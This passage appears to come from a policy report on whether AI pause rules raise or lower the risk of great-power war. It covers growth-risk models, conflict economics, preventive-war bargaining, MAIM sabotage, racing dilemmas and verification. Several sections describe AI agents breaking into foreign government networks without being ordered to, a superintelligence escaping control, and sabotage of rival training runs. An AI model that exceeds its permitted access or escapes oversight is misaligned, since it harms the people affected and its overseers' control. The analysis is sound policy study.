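The result also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If it comes from developing it, which is called a transition risk, total risk depends on how the yearly hazard changes with the speed of progress. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard, total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If doubling the speed makes the yearly hazard four times as high, total risk doubles. Safety spending can make fast progress less dangerous, but this result depends partly on the model's assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself.

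Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of a revised version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, takes the revision as proof that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely. But it also quotes a passage in which they accept that faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments. So even if stopping growth entirely would be a mistake, today's growth rate may not be the safest.

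Another assumption is that governments respond sensibly to danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, pay for wars and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. If so, an AI race could keep the hazard high even as wealth grew. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk.

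The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the 2020 version. A forum *Summary* of his paper explains that the danger in that model came from consumption, although the worst risks probably come from technology. In the 2024 version the danger comes from technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version withstands his criticism.

Safety rules are compatible with this model, in which growth makes people safer partly by leading them to accept strict regulation sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses earlier models of the same kind to argue that safety deserves more weight relative to growth as societies get richer. On that view, a rich society should give up some of its wealth to have Rule A.

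### How much risk growth is worth

Slower growth is also a loss in itself, apart from its effect on war or pandemics. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs that loss against existential risk. He asks how long people should use an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer. In his first model, people should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches g/δ, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when it reaches ten. How long that takes depends on γ.

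| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

He also assumes that the economy stops growing when people switch the AI off, which overstates the benefit of using it. Suppose instead that output would grow at 2% a year without the AI and that people discount future well-being at 4% a year. With γ at 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the stopping rule becomes (g − 0.02)/δ = v + 0.02/0.04, where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. People should then stop when v reaches 7.5, after 15 years instead of 40. With γ at 2, they should not use the AI at all.

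Jones's second model treats the danger as a one-time risk that people take when they first adopt the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in this model.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds very little tolerance for existential risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does, as in Bostrom's calculation.

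The second model can estimate how much a one-year delay must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose adopting the AI now carries a 3% risk, and output grows at 2% during the wait. With Jones's other assumptions, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.14 percentage points if γ is 2, or about 0.7 points if γ is 1. If γ is 2 and the AI would also halve the death rate, the required reduction is about 0.6 points. That figure already includes the ordinary deaths in Bostrom's calculation, so adding the two would count those deaths twice.

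These are larger than the 0.08 points of exposure that a year's delay adds on Ord's figures. For someone who cares about living standards, the lost growth may therefore be a bigger objection to Rule B than the longer exposure to other dangers. But the lost growth belongs in a separate column because it is not a change in the chance of any disaster.

### Whether lower income causes conflict

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, but that doesn't show that poverty causes war, because war also makes countries poor. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall to try to separate the two effects in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Many people there lived by farming that depended on rain, and war doesn't change the weather, so if conflict followed poor rains, lost income was a likely cause. The paper found that a five-percentage-point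 fall in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict the next year by about half.

Antonio Ciccone (2011) disputed this in a comment on the study. The original analysis used the change in rainfall from one year to the next, so a year of ordinary rain after a very wet year counted as a drop. Ciccone found that the result came from the very wet years, but the theory requires it to come from dry ones. In newer data, he found no link between rainfall and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rainfall predicted African incomes less well after 2000, so the newer data were a poor test of their claim.

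Commodity prices are a different test, because a country that exports coffee or copper rarely controls the world price. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found little evidence that falling prices started new wars, although higher prices seemed to make existing wars shorter and less deadly.

The type of income may matter more than the amount. In Colombia, Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that violence increased in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, but in oil-producing areas when oil prices rose. Coffee employs many people, so low prices make joining an armed group more attractive. Oil employs few people, and high prices give armed groups more to seize. AI income resembles oil income because it goes to a few companies with relatively few workers. Losing some of it might encourage violence less than losing the same amount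 of farm income.

### From African civil wars to great powers

The mechanisms in these studies hardly apply to the United States and China. Slower American growth would not leave the government too weak to stop rebels, and great-power wars do not start because unemployed farmers join a militia. Lower income would have to raise the risk of war through politics, for example by bringing aggressive leaders to power or tempting a government to distract voters with a foreign crisis.

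The two world wars are mixed evidence on whether slower growth makes war more likely. The Great Depression helped the Nazis take power and so contributed to the Second World War, but the First World War followed decades of growth and expanding trade. American output also fell by more than a quarter in the Depression, which is far worse than anything a one-year pause would plausibly cause.

Some theories predict that fast growth makes war more likely. In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one. Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Critics object that the count depends on which rivalries he chose and how he defined them.

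In these theories, uneven growth matters more than the average rate. Two countries with equal economies stay equal if both grow at 10% a year. But if AI raises growth to 10% in one while the other stays at 3%, the first economy will be 39% larger than the second after five years. A rule that slowed both countries could make such a shift less abrupt, while one that slowed only the leader would help the other catch up, which is dangerous according to Organski's theory. Any risk that leaders would attack to prevent such a shift is separate from any risk that poverty makes them more warlike.

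### The argument that richer is safer

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader argument against strict safety regulation, which is that wealth protects people from all kinds of danger, including those nobody has foreseen. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* applies this argument to AI. Rich, well-governed countries can spend heavily on problems as they appear, so they don't need to predict every one. This works much better for disasters that leave time for a response, such as an outbreak that spreads slowly, than for a nuclear war that is over in an hour.

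Some analysts have used this argument to estimate how many deaths regulation causes. Richer people tend to live longer, partly because they can afford safer cars, better food and more medical care. If a rule costs people money, they buy less of these things, and some of them die earlier. Ralph Keeney (1990) estimated how many such deaths a given cost would cause, and in 1991 the American judge Stephen Williams used the estimate to question a workplace safety rule. Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi (1999) estimated one death for every $15 million of lost income, or about $30 million in today's money. On that basis, a pause that cost $120 billion would cause about 4,000 deaths.

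Critics have good reasons to doubt numbers like this. Ill health also makes people poor, so the link between income and survival overstates how much extra money helps people survive. Some of the cost of regulation is income for other people, such as those paid to test models. Temporary downturns may also save lives in rich countries. Christopher Ruhm (2000) found that death rates in American states tended to fall when unemployment rose, partly because there were fewer fatal road accidents.

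The calculation is even less certain for AI, because much of the lost income would be profits and share gains, and wealthy investors are unlikely to give up medical care when their shares fall. Any deaths from lost income would also be ordinary deaths spread across the population, so they don't belong in the totals for war, pandemics or terrorism.

### What the three example rules would do

The following table applies the original African result to great powers, which probably overstates the effect. It uses a yearly chance of great-power war of 1.2% to 2.4%, based on counts of past wars, and assumes that a one-point fall in growth raises that chance by a tenth of its value.

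| Rule | Fall in American output | Added chance of a great-power war that year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03% | 0.004 to 0.007 points |
| B or C, without a crash | 0.4% | 0.05 to 0.1 points |
| B or C, with a crash | 3% | 0.4 to 0.7 points |

The figure for Rule A assumes that the rule would cause one month's worth of the loss that a pause would cause in a year. That may be too high, because the testing would mostly overlap with other work.

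If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe rose in the same proportion, Rule B would add at least 1,000 expected deaths without a crash and at least 7,500 with one. The existing nuclear danger accounts for at least 25,000 expected deaths a year. The most reasonable central estimate for the rule is much closer to zero, since researchers dispute the result even for the African countries, and great-power wars have different causes. The table is more useful for testing whether the verdict on a rule would change if the outcome were bad.

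The effect through safety spending is even smaller. If output were 1% lower and the background hazard were 0.08% a year, the annual hazard would be at most about 0.00016 percentage points higher under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, roughly 1/500 of the exposure from a one-year delay.

Rules B and C would cost the American economy about the same, but only Rule C would let Chinese developers catch up. Rule C could therefore change the risk of war even if lost income had no effect on that risk.

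A crash is the most serious danger from slower growth, and governments could make one less likely by announcing a pause and its end date well in advance. Companies could then postpone orders for chips and buildings instead of cancelling them. But advance notice would also give developers time to start their largest training runs before the pause begins.

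## Check how the rule could prevent war

Income lost to AI is only weakly linked to war, but AI could also lead to war more directly. A government may attack because it fears that a rival's AI will soon make resistance hopeless. Military AI may rush commanders into acting on a mistake. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers on its own, may break into a foreign government's network and set off a crisis. A rule can help prevent war only if it blocks one of these dangers, and it may do nothing about the others.

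### Why a state that expects to be overtaken may attack now

War is expensive, so two governments that know how a war would probably end could both do better by agreeing on a similar outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to a deal, because its rival knows it will be able to demand more later. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell for the finding that such a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides have complete information.

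In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 100 units, of which they can divide 20 now and 80 later. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all 100, and each loses 10 units to the war's damage. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, and both would prefer an even split. But one state is about to build an AI that will raise its chance of winning a later war to 95%.

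The other state can get at most 20 units now, so it needs at least 20 more later to match the 40 it expects from war. Once the leader has its AI, a war over the remaining 80 units is worth 0.95 × 80 − 10 = 66 to the leader. The leader would fight rather than keep less than that, so it will never concede more than 14. The other state can therefore expect at most 34 from peace and 40 from war, so it attacks, although an even split would have given each side 50.

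An agreed limit on AI could prevent this war. If the limit kept the leader's later chance of winning to 75%, the leader would value a later war at only 50 units. It could then credibly concede 30 units, and the weaker state would have no reason to attack. Higher losses from war would have the same effect. If nuclear weapons raised each side's losses to 30 units, attacking now would be worth only 20 to the weaker state, and the leader could offer that much at once.

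Doubt about the technology also makes peace more likely. Suppose the weaker state sees a 50% chance that the AI will fail to change the balance. If it does fail, the two states would split the remaining 80 units evenly. Waiting could then be worth 0.5 × 34 + 0.5 × 60 = 47 to the weaker state, which is more than the 40 it would get from war.

### Whether AI could shift power that far

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome nuclear deterrence too, for example by locating every nuclear submarine or stopping every missile fired in retaliation.

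Fearon himself doubts that AI could create a strategic monopoly. In his essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI would not provide a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one blow, or a perfect defence against them. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, war between nuclear powers remains as destructive as it is now, and the strongest motive for a preventive attack disappears.

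Governments act on what they believe, though. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders who fear a disarming strike might attack first even if one is technically impossible. It is unclear what Chinese leaders believe. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to watch American AI closely and to have enough spies to do it well. It adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doubts this has little reason to risk a war over the next large training run.

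### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think fear of a rival's AI may restrain both sides. A rival that loses control of a superintelligence endangers everyone, and one that keeps control can dictate terms to everyone else. Each state will therefore threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, by secretly interfering with training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. Because both sides expect this, neither dares to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

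They concede that such a standoff would have to be managed carefully to stay stable. They say governments should tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* takes the criticism further. Each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and neither could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate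 after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on the threat to strike first.

These objections are strongest against bombing. Secretly corrupting one training run would require access to one developer's systems, not hundreds of missiles. But sabotage doesn't deter anyone if the victim mistakes it for a software fault, and the victim may retaliate if it recognises what happened.

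Mazarr also expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would give either side absolute control. He thinks leaders will see clearly enough that progress is gradual, and that this will calm any temptation to attack. However, he accepts that a sudden breakthrough, or a widespread belief that one was near, could change that.

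If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, sabotage would slow AI even without a joint limit such as Rule B, so the rule would add less delay than it appears to. It would also do more to keep the peace, because inspections would replace some of the sabotage, which is a more dangerous way to slow AI.

### The argument that racing defeats itself

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to the case for such a race, which assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be extremely dangerous.

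If the assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that a limited attack would not provoke a nuclear response. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Its rivals might also hold back if they expected to win the race, but then the United States might lose it.

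Winning a race to superintelligence would bring other dangers. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which would also make it hardest to control. Whoever controlled the system would also have overwhelming power at home, which Katzke and Futerman consider incompatible with democratic checks.

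This argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually can support steady competition without believing that the winner will dominate the world, and Katzke and Futerman treat that position separately. Someone who accepts the assumptions may reply that a rival could sign an agreement and then build a superintelligence in secret. In that case the agreement would harm the side that obeyed it, so the argument for cooperation depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating in time.

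### How likely a preventive war is

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are less alarmed than the other two teams. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they listed the conditions that push governments towards preventive war and applied them to three AGI scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. They reach the same conclusion in the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

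The reason for this ranking is that a state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may be strong enough to attack without unacceptable losses. A state that is falling behind has more to fear, but it would have to start a war against a stronger rival over a machine that might never work.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such wars are rare. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. In the early 1960s, American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases are few, and a government might take greater risks if it believed an AI could end its independence.

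"Low in absolute terms" is also hard to use in a calculation. A 2% chance of war would be low, but it about equals the yearly rate of great-power war suggested by past wars. Burdette and Demelash's ranking is more useful than their estimate because it shows when a rule would matter most. If the greatest danger comes after one state has AGI and before its rival does, a rule that keeps the two states level prevents the monopoly that a state might fight to preserve.

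The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from the revised version. If leaders are more tempted to attack when they believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them may be dangerous, but keeping them ignorant seems reckless. Supporters of a treaty face the same problem, because they must persuade both governments that superintelligence is dangerous without persuading them that it is a weapon worth fighting over.

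The research institute RAND is also studying the question with a game called Breakwater, introduced in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Players compete in the AI race and can use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival. RAND uses the game to examine when players choose to attack and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect that choice. It describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they cannot yet be used to estimate a probability.

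### Why both countries may race anyway

Two governments can understand all these dangers and still race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simple model to show when this happens. Each of two countries chooses a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

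A country that accelerates while the other stays cautious gains an extra expected benefit of (0.5 − x)(A − B). With the invented values A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the extra benefit is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The result depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 24. The table gives each country's expected payoff.

| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
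| One accelerates | 74 for the faster, 26 for the cautious | 54 for the faster, 6 for the cautious |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost is 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other country does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious will not hold because each side gains by breaking it. When the cost is 30, a country prefers to be cautious if it trusts its rival to be cautious, and accelerates only if it expects the rival to accelerate. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma" and believe that superintelligence creates one.

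The two cases call for different rules. In the second case, inspections may be enough, because each government wants to be cautious once it knows that the other is. In the first, the agreement would also need penalties or a way to share the benefits, because a government that knows its rival is cautious is still tempted to overtake it. If sharing raised the benefit to the country that comes second from 20 to 70, the extra benefit from accelerating would fall to 0.3 × 30 = 9. That is less than the loss of 10, so inspections could then work.

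The model assumes that both governments agree on the size of the danger. If Washington puts it at 10 and Beijing puts it at 30, Washington accelerates no matter what Beijing does. Beijing expects this and accelerates too, because a payoff of 30 is better than 6. One government underestimating the danger is therefore enough to start a race.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives. Until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks the agreement. Suppose the shared cost is 10, and each country earns 5 units a round if both are cautious, 4 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone. If the chance of AGI is 10% a round, keeping the agreement is worth 105 units and breaking it about 91. At 50%, breaking it is worth more, at 67.5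 units compared with 65 for keeping it.

On these numbers, cooperation is easier while AGI still seems far away, which gives governments a reason to negotiate early. But Bostrom thinks a pause improves safety most if it comes late. Governments could set up inspections early and apply the strictest limits only when AI becomes more dangerous. The threat to accelerate works only if each side can detect cheating, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so much.

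The model is a limited guide to war because neither country in it can attack the other. It explains why states might race towards a dangerous shift in power, but explaining why one of them might fight to stop it requires the bargaining theory. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that accelerating might cause accidents and a public backlash that slow a country down, and that the second country to build AGI might gain by copying the first.

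### Military AI that shortens decisions

Wars can also start by mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the report was real. He correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Military AI can make such mistakes more dangerous if it produces convincing errors or leaves people less time to check them.

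A small loss of accuracy under time pressure can multiply the danger from false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two serious false alarms a year and that officers with an hour to investigate catch 99.9% of them. The chance that one slips through is about 1 in 500 a year. If faster weapons leave officers only ten minutes and they then catch 99%, the chance rises to about 1 in 50.

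Al Bayan's *An Algorithmic Error Could Ignite a War*, published in Arabic, describes a possible example from an analysis in the American magazine *The National Interest*. According to this account, an AI-assisted intelligence report on 26 September wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned the information was false. The account is second-hand and needs confirmation.

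In their countries' only agreement on this subject, the leaders of the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but a possible foundation for more. The agreement wouldn't have covered the error about the ship, because a human can make the final decision and still rely on a false report. A rule aimed at this danger would have to require either independent confirmation of AI-generated intelligence before forces move or a minimum time for human review.

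Limits on training runs barely affect this route. Armed forces could keep using existing models under Rules B and C, and these may make more mistakes than the more capable models that would have replaced them. A pause might still help a little if commanders used the year to test the systems they already have.

### AI agents in foreign government systems

An AI agent can cause an international incident without anyone ordering it to. The Hugging Face break-in affected a company, but the June 2026 intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, involved a government system. Australia is a close American ally, so it was unlikely to mistake the intrusion for an American attack. But if an American company's agent entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might well think the United States had attacked it.

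The Chinese government would see an intrusion from American computers but would not know whether an American official had ordered it. The best evidence would be the company's own records, which China could not inspect and might not trust. The US government would call the intrusion an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack. The company might also take days to discover what its AI agent had done.

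War games suggest that governments would struggle to identify the culprit. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players acting as American officials had trouble distinguishing between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and could not settle on a response in time to be useful. The games featured a deliberate campaign, so they don't measure how a government would react to an accident. But an accident that looked like part of such a campaign would be at least as hard to recognise.

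This route to war is probably less dangerous than a decisive shift in power. States already break into each other's networks constantly, and none of these intrusions has started a great-power war. The risk would grow if agents could damage power grids or military communications, or if many agents acted together. The most relevant rules would require developers to isolate agents during tests, keep records that outsiders can check, and report intrusions quickly. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents would be too long in a military crisis.

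### Verified limits

A limit on AI can reduce the fear of being overtaken only if each side can see that the other is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. They argue that inspections have worked best for weapons with these two features.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in their contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often look identical. Inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or watermarks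 that others can verify.

Rule B avoids part of this problem because it limits all the largest training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors have to measure a run's size but don't have to decide whether it is military. They still have to find any data centres that a government has hidden.

Inspectors don't have to find every violation, but they do have to find cheating before it produces an overwhelming advantage. In the earlier bargaining example, peace remains possible as long as the leader's later chance of winning is no higher than 87.5%, so a small secret programme that raised it from 50% to 60% would not justify an attack. How governments should respond to the cheating they find is a separate problem, because enforcement can itself lead to conflict.

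Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows how advanced the other is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes developers neglect safety and security. A pause would lengthen the period that worries Kreps, but inspections would let each side know more about the other during it.

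### Incident channels

A direct line between governments helps more with accidents than with races. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, while the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November, so it is too early to judge whether the arrangement will work.

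Experts in both countries had asked for something similar. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended diplomatic channels with China to cover the possible arrival of AGI. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese security research institute, argued that AI safety should be an important topic in any high-level talks, because instability can quickly spread from one country to others.

Earlier channels have a mixed record. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. But when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel helps only if officials answer and have useful information to share. After an agent intrusion, American officials must therefore be able to get the developer's records within hours and show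 Chinese officials enough of them to support the American explanation.

The channel will do little to calm a government that fears being overtaken and losing its independence, because a rival with hostile plans would also offer reassurance. Regular talks could still help the two sides negotiate limits that they can check.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it kept developing AI and its adversaries feared for their survival. They discuss restraint, a policy of not threatening another country's survival even after gaining the power to do so. It is hard to make this promise convincing, because a penalty for breaking it that looks large today may look trivial to a state about to dominate the world. The country's leaders or their aims may also change.

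Many of the usual ways to show good faith fail here. Spending money on a gesture proves little, because an aggressive government would also spend it to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready. A public promise may also prove little, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might no longer care about the damage to its reputation abroad.

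Patell and Guest find a deposit more promising. The United States would hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its word. In the bargaining example, the weaker state prefers peace only if it gets at least 20 units later, so the leader would have to deposit more than 20 to make its promise credible. The holder of the deposit would also have to be safe from the leader's pressure, which is hard to arrange when states fear that the leader will soon be able to coerce everyone.

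A stronger approach would make the threatening act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check every known system and confirm that no secret ones existed. Even a system that stayed within its limits might help invent new weapons or build a successor without those limits.

Modest reassurance might be enough to keep adversaries from attacking if they are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that it would abuse one. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, such as conducting regular diplomacy and writing a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave.

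Other proposals also try to prevent war without slowing AI. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. In a later podcast, RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), they blame much of the instability on the belief that the winner of the AI race will take everything.

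If governments would protect their data centres and reassure each other even without Rule B, the rule prevents fewer wars than it would if they otherwise did nothing. These measures can also support a pause, because a country has less reason to attack a rival it suspects of cheating if it could survive the cheating.

### What the three example rules would prevent

The next table summarises how each rule would affect the three routes to war. The entries are judgements based on the arguments above, and they leave out ways a rule could provoke a war.

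| Rule | Fear of being overtaken | Errors by military AI | Intrusions by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost no effect | No effect | No effect, because the tests cover only biological misuse |
| B | Lower in both countries while inspections work | Little effect | Slightly lower, because more capable agents arrive later |
| C | Lower in China, possibly higher in the United States | Little effect | Slightly lower for American agents |

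Only Rule B could avert many expected deaths by preventing war, but it would have to reduce the risk of war substantially to outweigh its harms. A year's delay adds at least 25,000 expected deaths from ordinary nuclear danger, if superintelligence would otherwise have removed that danger. Assume that 15% of great-power wars (the middle of the range estimated earlier) would end with nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people, and that Rule B halves the chance of a war over AI. Without the rule, the chance of such a war would then need to be about 3.3% for the rule to break even on nuclear deaths alone (0.5 × 15% × 3.3% × 10 million ≈ 25,000). Burdette and Demelash call the chance "low", which could mean more or less than 3.3%.

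The assumption that Rule B would halve the risk is also generous for a one-year pause. If the two countries resume the race where they left off, the dangerous shift in power comes a year later and is just as large. The rule prevents a war only if the pause produces something lasting, such as a permanent inspection system, an agreement to resume at the same pace, or defences that make a sudden attack less likely to succeed.

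## Check how the rule could provoke war

A rule that calms two rivals can also give them something new to fight about. Governments might bomb a data centre to enforce an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating on it. Controls on chips could make China more willing to fight over Taiwan. A country that pauses AI development alone might look weak, and one that exempts its armed forces from the rule might push AI work into weapons.

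Small changes in the risk of a great-power war matter. If 15% of such wars would end with nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people, as assumed earlier, each percentage-point increase in the risk adds at least 15,000 expected deaths (0.01 × 15% × 10 million).

### Enforcing an agreement by force

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is unusually explicit about the use of force. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. It treats any unauthorised run above that limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. A member state with credible evidence of such an attempt may take "Protective Actions" against the country responsible, even if that country never joined the agreement. These include hacking the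 project, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Under the draft, force is a last resort, and except in emergencies a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and other countries may still attack it later if it tries to build superintelligence.

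These limits are weakest for attacks on countries outside the agreement, where the danger of war is greatest, because neither those countries nor their allies have promised not to retaliate. An Executive Council reviews each attack, but at first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus, so either could block a ruling against itself. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to armed attack, and most international lawyers reject the use of force against a distant threat.

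MIRI's researchers reply that the threat of force makes the agreement work, and that written conditions make misuse less likely than unwritten ones. States may also sabotage one another's AI projects even without an agreement. The researchers cite Iraq and Iran as precedents, but accept that precedents show only that governments can take such action, not that it works.

The best-known precedent is Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to a bomb but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons material. Defenders of the strike answer that Iraq might have found a way to use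 it, and that the delay lasted until the Gulf War of 1991 ended the programme.

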